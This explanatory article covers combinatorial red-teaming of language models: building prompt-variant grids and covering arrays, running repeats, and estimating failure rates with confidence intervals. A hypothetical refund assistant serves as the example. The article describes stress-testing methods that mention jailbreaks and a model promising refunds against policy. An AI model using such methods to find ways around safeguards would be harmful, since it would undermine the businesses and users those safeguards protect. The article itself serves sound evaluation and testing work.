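# Combinatorial Red-Teaming of Language Models with Many Prompt Variants and Repeated Runs

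## What combinatorial red-teaming is

In combinatorial red-teaming, testers take a request a user might make of a language model and write dozens or hundreds of versions of it by combining features of wording and presentation. They send each version to the model several times and count how often the model does something it should not do. This helps them look for failures that appear only with particular wordings, or only occasionally with the same wording, and estimate how often they occur.

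Combinatorial red-teaming is one kind of red-teaming, which the US standards institute NIST defines in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that red-teaming is adversarial, with people or automated agents trying to elicit harmful, unsafe or policy-violating behaviour, whereas a benchmark uses fixed inputs. Much of the published work deals with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. Red-teaming traditionally produced a list of discoveries, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that testers now increasingly report rates and use them to claim that one system is safer than another.

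### The terms, and a refund assistant

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant on a language model. The assistant may explain the refund policy and pass a case to staff, but it must never promise a refund outside company policy. A customer wants a refund on a jacket bought 60 days ago, but the policy only allows refunds within 30 days.

The *target model* is the language model or AI system under test, here the assistant together with its standing instructions and settings. (Chouldechova and colleagues treat the response as a function of the prompt and the configuration, so changing the instructions can change the results.) The *request* is what the customer asks for, regardless of wording. A *prompt variant* is one particular wording or presentation of that request, and a *tactic* is a general way of reframing it, such as role-play or a change of language. A *repeat* is another run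 of the same variant with no earlier conversation in its context. A *failure* is an output that breaks a criterion the testers set before the test. The *judge*, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether an output is a failure. The *failure rate* of a variant is the probability that a single run of it produces a failure.

The shop's testers vary four features of the customer's message:

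| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Tone | polite, neutral, angry |
| Customer's story | no explanation, a spell in hospital, an unwanted gift |
| Format | single paragraph, bulleted list, form with headings |
| Place of the request | opening line, middle, last line |

Three values for each of four features give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 variants. N is the number of variants per request, and M is the number of runs per variant. With N = 81 and M = 10, testing one request takes 810 runs.

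### Why one test of one prompt misleads

Suppose a tester sends one polite version once, and the assistant declines. The tester has learned something about one wording and one random draw.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. In ordinary use the software then draws a token at random from those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the token's probability is

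pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a support agent that has received a refund message. Four candidate tokens, each representing a different action, have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
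| Ask for detail | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1 the agent turns the customer down in about 2 runs of 100, so a tester who sends the message once will probably not see this. Each token drawn also affects the ones after it, because the model computes the next scores from all the text so far. A reply that opens with "Good news" tends to continue differently from one that opens with "Unfortunately".

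Wording affects the scores themselves. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that models refused, replaced one word in each with a synonym, and collected ten answers to every prompt. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an inert word instead changed refusals by at most 2 points, so editing alone does not explain the drop.

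A model can respond differently to the same prompt on repeated runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, using five random seeds (starting points for random sampling) at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts (refusal, partial answer or compliance) across the twenty runs. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Changing the temperature caused part of this variation, but at a constant temperature of 1.0 the verdict still varied across seeds for 13% to 24% of prompts.

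For one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time. The model refuses many of the prompts every time, which raises that figure. The mismatches fall on the borderline prompts, which testers most need to know about.

### Variation at temperature 0

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time at that setting. This should make the output repeatable, but on hosted models it often doesn't. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran a set of harmless prompts ten times each on two hosted Claude models at temperature 0, and found exact-match rates of 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

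The cause is rounding combined with server traffic. Computers store only a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the software adds. Other users' traffic can therefore change the last digits of the scores.

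*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the effect in one open model. Engineers asked the model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generation was slower. Customers of a hosted model usually cannot make that change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, besides batch size, the number and version of the graphics processors affect the answers.

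Rounding differences this small matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 token choices by a small model, processing each text alone and then in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 choices, all where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. Processing the texts alone a second time changed none. Batching can therefore switch an assistant between "can" and "can't" only when it scores the two almost equally.

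A tester learns less from ten repeats at temperature 0 than from ten at temperature 1, because most of the repeats at temperature 0 redo nearly the same computation. Larsen recommends one run per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The relevant temperature is the one at which the shop runs its assistant.

### The procedure

Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, the guide to an open-source testing tool, describes a general cycle of generating adversarial inputs, running them through the application, evaluating the outputs, analysing the weaknesses, and re-running the tests after a fix. The guide recommends automation because there are many possible inputs and the outputs vary between runs. Combinatorial red-teaming follows the same cycle with a planned set of prompt variants and a planned number of repeats.

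Testers first define what counts as a failure, before they see any outputs. If they decided after reading the replies, they could adjust the criterion to suit the result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counts every output that the judge does not label safe and coherent as a failure, including gibberish. The shop might instead record gibberish separately, and decide that "I'll make sure you get your money back" is a failure but "I'll ask my manager" is not.

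Next they list the prompt features and tactics. Promptfoo's *Architecture* separates what to test ("plugins") from how to deliver it ("strategies"), and a test generator combines the two. The refund test needs the same separation, so the values on the list must not change the request itself. For example, the list can't include a story in which the jacket arrived torn, because the policy might then allow the refund and a promise would be correct.

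Each variant combines one value from each feature. Four features with three values each give 81 variants, and testers can run all of them. Ten such features would give 59,049. For that many, testers use a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t features appears at least once.

Each variant then gets ten runs, each in a new conversation and all under the same settings. Broadwater treats each run as an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure, but calls this an approximation because server conditions can make neighbouring runs resemble each other. Shuffling the 810 runs helps by preventing a busy hour from falling entirely on the angry variants.

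The judge scores every output. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, it takes the response and the original request and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. In automated set-ups, models can fill all the main roles. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists an attacking model, a target model and a judge model as the typical components. Any judge makes some mistakes. For example, a simple rule that searches for the phrase "refund approved" would miss "your money is on its way".

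The testers then re-run the variants that produced a failure. Monteuuis and colleagues point out that single-shot scoring treats a prompt that works once in ten attempts the same as one that works all ten times. Large grids can also mislead by chance. If all 81 variants had the same true failure rate of 5%, there would still be about a 61% chance that at least one of them failed three or more times in its ten runs, and that variant would look like a special weakness of the assistant. Re-running the variant corrects this, provided the testers estimate its failure rate only from the new runs.

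Last, the testers report failure rates, along with N, M, the settings, the criterion and a confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true rate). The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the security organisation OWASP, also stresses reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. The usual headline number is the *attack success rate* (ASR), which is ambiguous unless the testers say whether it is the share of attempts that produce a failure or the share of requests that do so at least once. If 12 of the 810 refund runs fail, the ASR is 1.5% over attempts. Over requests it is 100%, because the test had only one request and that request failed at least once in 810 tries.

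### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

Testers may want to know whether any wording gets the assistant to promise the refund, or how often the assistant promises it. These aims call for different designs.

Trying new wordings is usually more likely to find a failure than repeating the same one. If one variant in ten fails every time and the rest never fail, ten runs of a single randomly chosen variant have a 10% chance of finding the problem. One run each of ten independently chosen variants has a 65% chance. Testers should also use earlier results to choose what to try next. For example, if they are looking for an unwanted promise and an angry message nearly produces one, they should write more angry messages and stop once the model makes the promise. NVIDIA similarly describes red-teaming as an activity that values exploration and novelty over repeatability. The share of failed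 runs in such a search is a poor measure of how often the model fails, because the tester was steering towards failures.

The testers choose the variants and the number of repeats in advance, and complete all 810 runs, so that early results don't bias the estimate. Broadwater likewise samples repeatedly from a structured set of risk categories, because adaptive probing of a few prompts exposes worst cases but gives no interpretable failure frequency. Ten repeats can still miss infrequent failures, since a variant with a 5% failure rate passes all ten of its runs about 60% of the time.

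An estimated failure rate also depends on the mix of prompts it is measured over. The refund grid gives each tone a third of the runs, but real customers don't write in those proportions. If the assistant fails in 6% of runs with an angry message and 0.5% of the others, the average over the grid is 2.3%. If only one real message in twenty is angry, the rate across the shop's actual mail is about 0.8%, assuming the other features matter little. The shop has to get the share of angry messages from its own correspondence, because the grid can't supply it.

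## Covering combinations of prompt features with fewer tests

The refund test has only 81 variants. Ten features with four values each would give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 prompts for a single request, and testing each prompt ten times would take more than ten million runs.

Software testers faced the same problem long before language models. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, describes a phone app that has to work under 172,800 combinations of device settings. Testing them all at 15 minutes each would take about 24 staff-years.

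The testers can avoid running every combination because a failure usually depends on only a few of the settings. Suppose the assistant promises a refund whenever an angry customer writes in a bulleted list, whatever the rest of the message looks like. Nine of the 81 variants contain that pair, and any one of them exposes the problem. So the testers only need a set of prompts in which every pair of values appears at least once. That set can be small because each prompt contains many pairs. A prompt with ten features, for example, contains 45 pairs.

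A *factor* is a feature that the testers vary, such as tone, and a *value* is one of its settings, such as angry. A t-way combination fixes the values of t factors, so "angry, in a bulleted list" is a two-way combination. The *t-way coverage* of a set of prompts is the share of all valid t-way combinations that appear in it. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write this as

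CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in the test set D, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones.

A covering array has t-way coverage of 100%. CA(N; t, k, v) is an array with N rows and k columns, where each column has v possible values and any t columns contain all vᵗ combinations of their values at least once. Each row is a prompt variant and each column is a factor, so N is still the number of variants per request. t is the *strength* of the array, and testers call an array of strength 2 *pairwise*.

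For ten factors with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues cover every three-way combination with 151 tests, while random selection needs more than 900. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log k, where v is the number of values per factor, t is the strength (the number of factors in each combination), and k is the number of factors. Adding factors therefore requires few extra tests. For example, a panel of 34 on-off switches has 17 billion possible settings, but 33 tests cover all its three-way combinations. Adding values requires more tests, and each step up in strength multiplies the number by about v. Small arrays are difficult to find by hand, so testers use generators. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several, including ACTS, PICT, AETG and CASA.

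### A nine-row array for the refund assistant

The refund test has four factors with three values each. Nine variants are enough to cover every pair of values from different factors, so the array below is a CA(9; 2, 4, 3). It follows a pattern from *The Combinatorial Explosion*, a guide for software testers, which uses letters in place of the values.

| Row | Tone | Customer's story | Format | Place of the request |
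|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polite | no explanation | single paragraph | opening line |
| 2 | polite | spell in hospital | bulleted list | middle |
| 3 | polite | unwanted gift | form with headings | last line |
| 4 | neutral | no explanation | bulleted list | last line |
| 5 | neutral | spell in hospital | form with headings | opening line |
| 6 | neutral | unwanted gift | single paragraph | middle |
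| 7 | angry | no explanation | form with headings | middle |
| 8 | angry | spell in hospital | single paragraph | last line |
| 9 | angry | unwanted gift | bulleted list | opening line |

Checking one pair of columns, format and place, shows that all nine combinations appear. The single paragraph has the request in the opening line (row 1), the middle (row 6) and the last line (row 8). The bulleted list has it in the middle (row 2), the last line (row 4) and the opening line (row 9). The form has it in the last line (row 3), the opening line (row 5) and the middle (row 7).

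The same is true of the other five pairs of columns. The six pairs of columns have nine combinations each, or 54 in total. Each of the nine rows covers six combinations, which also makes 54, so every combination appears exactly once. An array with fewer rows could not cover them all, because tone and story alone have nine combinations.

The array covers a smaller share of three-way combinations, one third (36 of 108). For example, an angry customer with a hospital story appears only in row 8, where the message is a single paragraph. If the assistant gives in only when such a customer fills in a form, all nine rows will pass.

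The cause of a failure in row 8 is also unclear. None of the row's six pairs of values appears in any other row, so any of them could be responsible. Kuhn and colleagues warn that test results alone usually leave many possible causes, so testers have to run further tests, for example by changing one feature of row 8 at a time.

Some combinations may be impossible. If the shop's form requires a reason, no customer can send row 7. Deleting the row would leave five other pairs untested, including an angry tone with the request in the middle. Kuhn and colleagues advise testers to give the generator a list of forbidden combinations, so that it builds an array that avoids them.

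### How many factors a software failure needs

A pairwise array is certain to find a failure only if the failure depends on the values of one or two factors and happens every time those values occur. Kuhn and colleagues collected failure reports from several kinds of software and counted how many variables had to take particular values for each failure to appear. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures for each number of variables.

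| System | One variable | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| NASA scientific database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Network security protocols | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% |
| TCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% |

No failure took more than six variables to trigger. Researchers planted the errors in the TCAS software, while the failures in the other systems arose naturally. Kuhn and colleagues derive an "interaction rule" from these data, which states that one or two factors trigger most failures and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more. They call the evidence suggestive, not conclusive. Pairwise testing would have missed 3% of the failures in the medical devices but 38% of those in the network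 protocols, so the number of variables to test in combination depends on the system.

One possible explanation is the way programmers write conditions. A program might fail only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, because the faulty line is inside two "if" statements. Kuhn and colleagues found that, of 7,685 such conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved a single variable and 94% at most two. In most of the systems, though, failures needed more variables than the conditions did. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use remove the simple failures first and leave the complicated ones. The same could happen with a language model whose developer has fixed the obvious jailbreaks. However, the medical devices were in use too, and two thirds of their failures still needed only one variable.

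### Covering arrays on language models

In an early attempt, *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023), Garn, Kampel and Leithner treated each word of a yes/no question as a factor and its synonyms as the values, and used a pairwise array to choose which synonyms to combine. They assumed that the new sentences kept the original meaning, so they used the original question's known answer as the correct answer to each one. This assumption is the weak point, since several small shifts in meaning within one sentence can add up to a different question. They ran the sentences on two models, T5 and LLaMA, to show that the procedure was workable.

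In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues varied the order of the answers in multiple-choice questions. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but the researchers used six, chosen so that any three answers appear in every possible order relative to one another. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo questions from eight subjects and counted a question as failed if any of the six new orders changed the model's choice. The share of questions that failed ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra.

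In four subjects they also ran all the other orders. The six orders in the array caught 78% to 100% of the questions whose answers changed in the full set, for example 63 of 70 in business ethics. The experiment didn't compare the array with six random orders, so it doesn't show that the array was a good choice. If a question's answer changes in six of the 23 alternative orders, six random orders will catch it 88% of the time.

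The algebra result is also weak evidence about the effect of order. The model got 21% of the algebra questions right, no better than guessing, and a model that is guessing will change its answers under almost any treatment. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes answered differently when they repeated the same order. They suggest that arrays for language models may need to include each combination more than once.

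### How the choice of factors changes the guarantee

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gives covering arrays a harder test, using four models that answer questions about images. Wan and Wang damaged both the image and the question. They blurred or compressed the image, added noise, or changed its brightness or contrast, each at four strengths. They gave the question typing errors, wrong neighbouring keys, misread characters, odd spacing or odd capitals, also at four strengths. Each original therefore had 20 damaged images and 20 damaged questions, or 400 combinations. They ran all 400 for 1,500 questions on each model, plus the undamaged versions and each kind of damage alone, and collected about 2.6 million answers in total. From these answers they could calculate what any smaller test using the same combinations would have found.

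This grid can naturally be divided into two factors or four. If the damaged image is one factor with 20 values and the damaged question is another, pairwise coverage requires all 400 combinations. If the type of image damage, its strength, the type of text damage and its strength are separate factors, 25 rows are enough. Both designs have 100% pairwise coverage, but the second tests each pair of damage types at only one of the 16 strength combinations. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL gave the right answer with either a slightly blurred image or a mildly misread question alone, but changed "Black" to "Brown" when given both. That failure is a four-way combination in the four-factor design, so a 25-row array will usually miss it.

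Wan and Wang then took the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly both without damage and with each kind of damage alone. The models failed between 26% and 29% of these questions under at least one combination of damage, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers were wrong. With 25 tests per question, pairwise arrays found 53% of the affected questions for one Qwen model and 57% for the other, while random selection found 43% to 44%. Starting with the strongest damage found 65% to 68%, more than the best of the 64 arrays that Wan and Wang tried on each model. Ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80%.

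Chance doesn't explain much of this. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes turned into failures. The arrays did worse than the strongest-first rule because they spread the tests evenly over mild and severe damage, and severe damage caused more failures. Spreading tests evenly makes sense when the testers have no idea where the failures are, but here they had a fairly good idea.

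Researchers have disagreed about whether coverage is related to errors at all. Li and colleagues argued that it wasn't, for ordinary inputs to neural networks. In response, Cody and colleagues trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. As the rotation increased from 0 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 99% to 17%, and the share of two-way combinations in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones rose from 0 to 28%. But the relationship disappeared when they left out the one factor, out of four, that responded to rotation. High coverage is reassuring only if the factors include whatever makes the model fail, and testers often don't know what that is.

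### Measuring coverage inside the model

One response is to take the factors from the model itself. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, feed a model 100 harmful prompts and record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute along the way. They then use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to reduce these lists to 64 directions. Every test prompt x gets a score on each direction j:

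fⱼ(x) = vⱼᵀ(h(x) − μ₀)

Here h(x) is the hidden state for the prompt, μ₀ is the average over the 100 harmful prompts and vⱼ is the direction. Wei and colleagues calculate six coverage measures from these scores. The measure closest to a pairwise array is the share of the 2,016 pairs of directions for which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold on both directions.

To check the measures, they padded a set of harmful prompts with harmless ones, which should add nothing to a safety test and so should not raise the score. On one benchmark, averaged over three models of about 7 billion parameters, the new measures' combined score rose by 0.8%, while a combined score from older measures, which count the activity of individual neurons, rose by 21.6%.

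Unlike a covering array, this method can detect when two values have almost the same effect on the model. It is less useful for deciding what to test next, because the directions have no names like "angry" or "bulleted list", so a tester can't easily write a prompt to fill a gap. It also needs access to the hidden states, which companies rarely give to users of their hosted models. The results also depend on the thresholds. For one of the three models, the original prompts already activated practically every pair of directions, so the pairwise measure could barely rise.

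### What changes when the program is a language model

For conventional testing, Kuhn and colleagues tell testers to divide the inputs into groups that the program should handle the same way and to pick a value from each to represent the group. In their example of an office access system, 4:00 am and 7:03 am belong together because the same rules apply to all times before 9 am. They admit that this ideal may not hold in practice, even for conventional programs. Testers have much less reason to think that a language model responds the same way to all angry messages, given that Zhang and colleagues lowered refusals by swapping a single word for a synonym. If row 9 passes, the testers have learned about only one wording of an angry message in a bulleted list. They could write a new angry message for each of the three angry rows to sample more wordings, but then they can't easily tell whether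 a failure comes from the combination or from the wording.

A covering array also sets every factor in every row. This is harmless for tone and format, since every message has some tone and some format. But if the factors are ten tactics that can each be on or off, many rows will turn on five or more, and the resulting prompt may no longer read as the same request. *TCARD* (2026) describes a design that avoids this by including exactly three of 15 prompt components at a time. It uses 21 prompts to find which components help or hurt a model's performance on arithmetic problems. Those prompts can contain at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, so the design gives up pairwise coverage to keep the prompts readable.

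Randomness is a bigger difference between language models and conventional programs. A conventional program with a two-factor fault usually fails every time the two values meet, so one passing test is usually enough to rule out a fault in that pair. Cody and colleagues point out that machine-learning systems have faults that don't reliably recur, and that testing each combination once may be inadequate. Suppose the assistant promises a refund in 20% of runs when an angry customer uses a bulleted list, and never otherwise. Only row 9 has that pair, and a single run of it has an 80% chance of passing.

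The full grid of 81 variants contains the pair nine times, so running each variant once would miss the problem only 13% of the time (0.8⁹). The testers could get the same 13% from the array by running each row nine times, but that also takes 81 runs. The array therefore saves no runs for pairs once the testers need the repeats, and the full grid also covers the three-way and four-way combinations. The array is worth using when the grid is too big to run even once, as it is with ten features.

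### Whether few factors matter in language models

The interaction rule comes from programs in which people wrote the conditions. A language model computes its answer from all the words in the prompt at once, so applying the rule to language models requires separate evidence.

Some evidence suggests that tests of small combinations can predict results for larger ones. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested classifiers on inputs with one or two kinds of alteration, then trained a second model to predict the results for three and four alterations together. Its error in predicting average accuracy was below 7%. But four of the five tasks used images, and the fifth was text classification. Predicting an average is also easier than predicting the rare combination that makes a model fail, which is usually what a red team wants to find.

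In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a model's score for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question into contributions from single words, pairs and larger groups of words. The contributions of 3% to 5% of the groups were enough to nearly reproduce the score. This resembles the interaction rule in that few groups matter, but some of those groups are large, and the large ones were the least stable. In one question, a trivial change to the surrounding template, such as writing "Answers" in capitals, moved the contribution of "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61, but moved that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06. The study examined words within a question, not tactics, so the result applies only loosely to red-teaming.

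Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, come closer to the refund grid. They asked five OpenAI models to solve 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. For each prompt that changed all three features, they compared the actual score with a prediction:

I = Y_actual − (Y_base + Δ_format + Δ_persona + Δ_urgency)

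Y_base is the score with a plain prompt, and each Δ is the effect of changing one feature alone. With GPT-4o-mini, the plain prompt scored 73.8%. Adding the separate effects of a structured format (JSON), an expert persona and moderate urgency gave a prediction of 85.4%, but the combined prompt scored 73.2%, which is 12.2 points lower. All eight combinations scored below their predictions with this model. With the two GPT-4.1 models, combined prompts scored above the predictions by an average of less than 2 points.

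Jadhav and colleagues call I a three-way interaction, but it also includes interactions between pairs of features. If JSON and urgency interfere with each other, I will be negative whatever the persona. That may be what happened, since the score was 73.2% with both a generic and an expert persona. A pairwise array would include that pair. The experiment is good evidence that testing one feature at a time can mislead, at least for some models, but it doesn't show that failures require three factors. The combined prompt also did about as well as the plain one, so the features cancelled each other's benefits but didn't make the model fail.

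Another difficulty is that a failure may be common only when several features appear together, even if those features don't interact. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) reports that the effects of separate cues in a prompt are largely additive in log-odds, meaning that each cue multiplies the odds of an output by a roughly fixed amount. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of runs, and each of four cues multiplies the odds of failure by five, regardless of which others are present. The failure rate is then 0.5% with one cue, 2.4% with two, 11% with three and 38% with all four.

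In a grid of ten features, a pairwise array guarantees that any two of those cues appear together in some row, and a three-way array guarantees the same for any three. Neither array is guaranteed to contain the prompt that fails 38% of the time. If the other features make no difference, the chance that all ten runs pass is 78% for a row with two of the cues and 31% for a row with three.

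## Estimating a failure rate from repeated runs

### One variant

Suppose an angry refund message in a bulleted list has a failure rate of p. A single run passes with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all M of them pass with probability (1 − p)ᴹ, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

If p = 1%, ten runs have about a 10% chance of showing at least one failure, and 100 runs have a 63% chance. For a 95% chance, 0.99ᴹ must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives M ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, so the testers need 299 runs. Kaur (2026) gets the same number in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

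| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance that ten runs all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 14 | 11% |
| 5% | 59 | 60% |
| 1% | 299 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99% |

When testers look for at least one failure across many runs, the judge's mistakes can count as failures. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100, 299 runs of a variant that never fails have a 95% chance of producing at least one false failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an extreme case in which researchers sent unchanged requests several times. The measured attack success rate was 100% with a check that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% with a model judge, and 42% in an informal manual review. Testers who report whether a request ever failed should therefore read the flagged replies themselves.

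To estimate the failure rate, the testers divide the number of failures, x, by M. Three failures in ten runs give 30%, but rates well above and below that could easily produce the same count. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* gives the range. Its lower end is the rate at which x or more failures would have only a 2.5% chance of occurring, and its upper end is the rate at which x or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to the harmful replies that a model gives to one fixed prompt. For a 95% interval, the two ends solve

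Σⱼ₌ₓᴹ C(M, j) p_lowʲ (1 − p_low)ᴹ⁻ʲ = 0.025

Σⱼ₌₀ˣ C(M, j) p_highʲ (1 − p_high)ᴹ⁻ʲ = 0.025

where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the M runs fail. Three failures in ten runs give an interval of 7% to 65%, and 30 in 100 give 21% to 40%. Ten times as many runs make the interval about a third as wide.

The interval is called exact because it contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, however small M is. The usual textbook formula, x/M plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has no such guarantee, and when x is 0 it gives an interval of zero width.

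If no run fails, the lower end is 0 and only the upper end is of interest. The testers can then put the whole 5% on that side and solve (1 − p)ᴹ = 0.05, which gives

p_high = 1 − 0.05^(1/M)

For 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is close to 3/M when the number of runs, M, is large. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It is less accurate for small M. With ten runs and no failures, the upper bound is 26%, not 30%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval with 2.5% on each side even when there are no failures, which raises the bound for 300 runs to 1.2%. Both conventions are in use, so a report should state which one it follows.

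The 95% guarantee also depends on fixing M in advance. When Nazeri and colleagues plotted the interval as replies came in, it jumped each time a harmful reply appeared. A tester who stops when the interval looks low therefore loses the guarantee.

When failures are very rare, sampling usually finds none, and the lower bound stays at zero. Nazeri and colleagues instead use the model's token probabilities directly. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the testers can search for failing replies and add up their probabilities. Suppose the assistant opens with "Good news" with probability 0.004 and then promises the refund with probability 0.3. The failure rate is at least 0.004 × 0.3 = 0.12%, even if the search has missed other failing replies. This bound doesn't depend on luck in sampling, but the testers need access to the token probabilities, and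 a reply that has already failed must count as a failure however it continues. The shop would have to decide whether a promise still counts if the assistant withdraws it in the next sentence.

### Many variants

To estimate the average failure rate over all the ways customers might word the request, the testers can draw N wordings at random, run each M times and average the results. The average can be wrong because, by chance, the sample contains too many or too few wordings that often cause failures, or because the runs of each wording fail more or less often than its true failure rate.

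Let pᵢ be the failure rate of variant i, and let "between" be the variance of these rates across all wordings. Even if the testers knew every pᵢ in their sample exactly, the average of N of them would have a variance of between/N. They don't know them exactly. One run of variant i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of M runs has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/M. Averaging over N variants divides this by N again. If "within" is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), then

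Var(mean) = between/N + within/(NM)

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive this in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* for AI agents that attempt each task in a set several times. M appears only in the second term, so more repeats can remove the run-to-run noise but not change the first term. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, similarly notes that repeating one prompt averages out the randomness in choosing tokens, but measuring the effect of phrasing requires a sample of prompts.

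Repeats of one prompt are not independent evidence about other wordings because they all share the same pᵢ. If the angry bulleted message is unusually weak, all hundred runs of it will reflect that. The testers will have a precise estimate of pᵢ for that message, but they will have tested only one angry message.

To illustrate the effect of ignoring this, Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success rates drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and ran each task 20 times. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 2.5 percentage points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. The discrepancy grows with more runs per task. With 100 runs per task, the formula above gives an expected standard error of 6.5 points, only slightly below the 6.8 expected with 20, but the figure that assumes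 independence falls to about 1.1.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same thing with real models. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. To measure how alike the runs of one problem are, they used the intraclass correlation,

ρ = between / (between + within)

which is 0 if all problems are equally hard for the model and 1 if every problem always passes or always fails. Pooling the runs understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (M − 1)ρ. The median ρ was 0.74, so with five runs the factor is about 4, and 495 runs contain about as much information about new problems as 124 single runs of different problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

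These figures may not carry over to red-teaming. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3, which makes runs more alike, and two programming problems probably differ more than two wordings of a refund request. The split between prompt and run-to-run variance also depends on what the testers measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt accounted for 4% of the variance in fluency and run-to-run variation for 34%. On another measure of the same kind of output, the shares were 36% and 11%.

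### Calculating the split from the results

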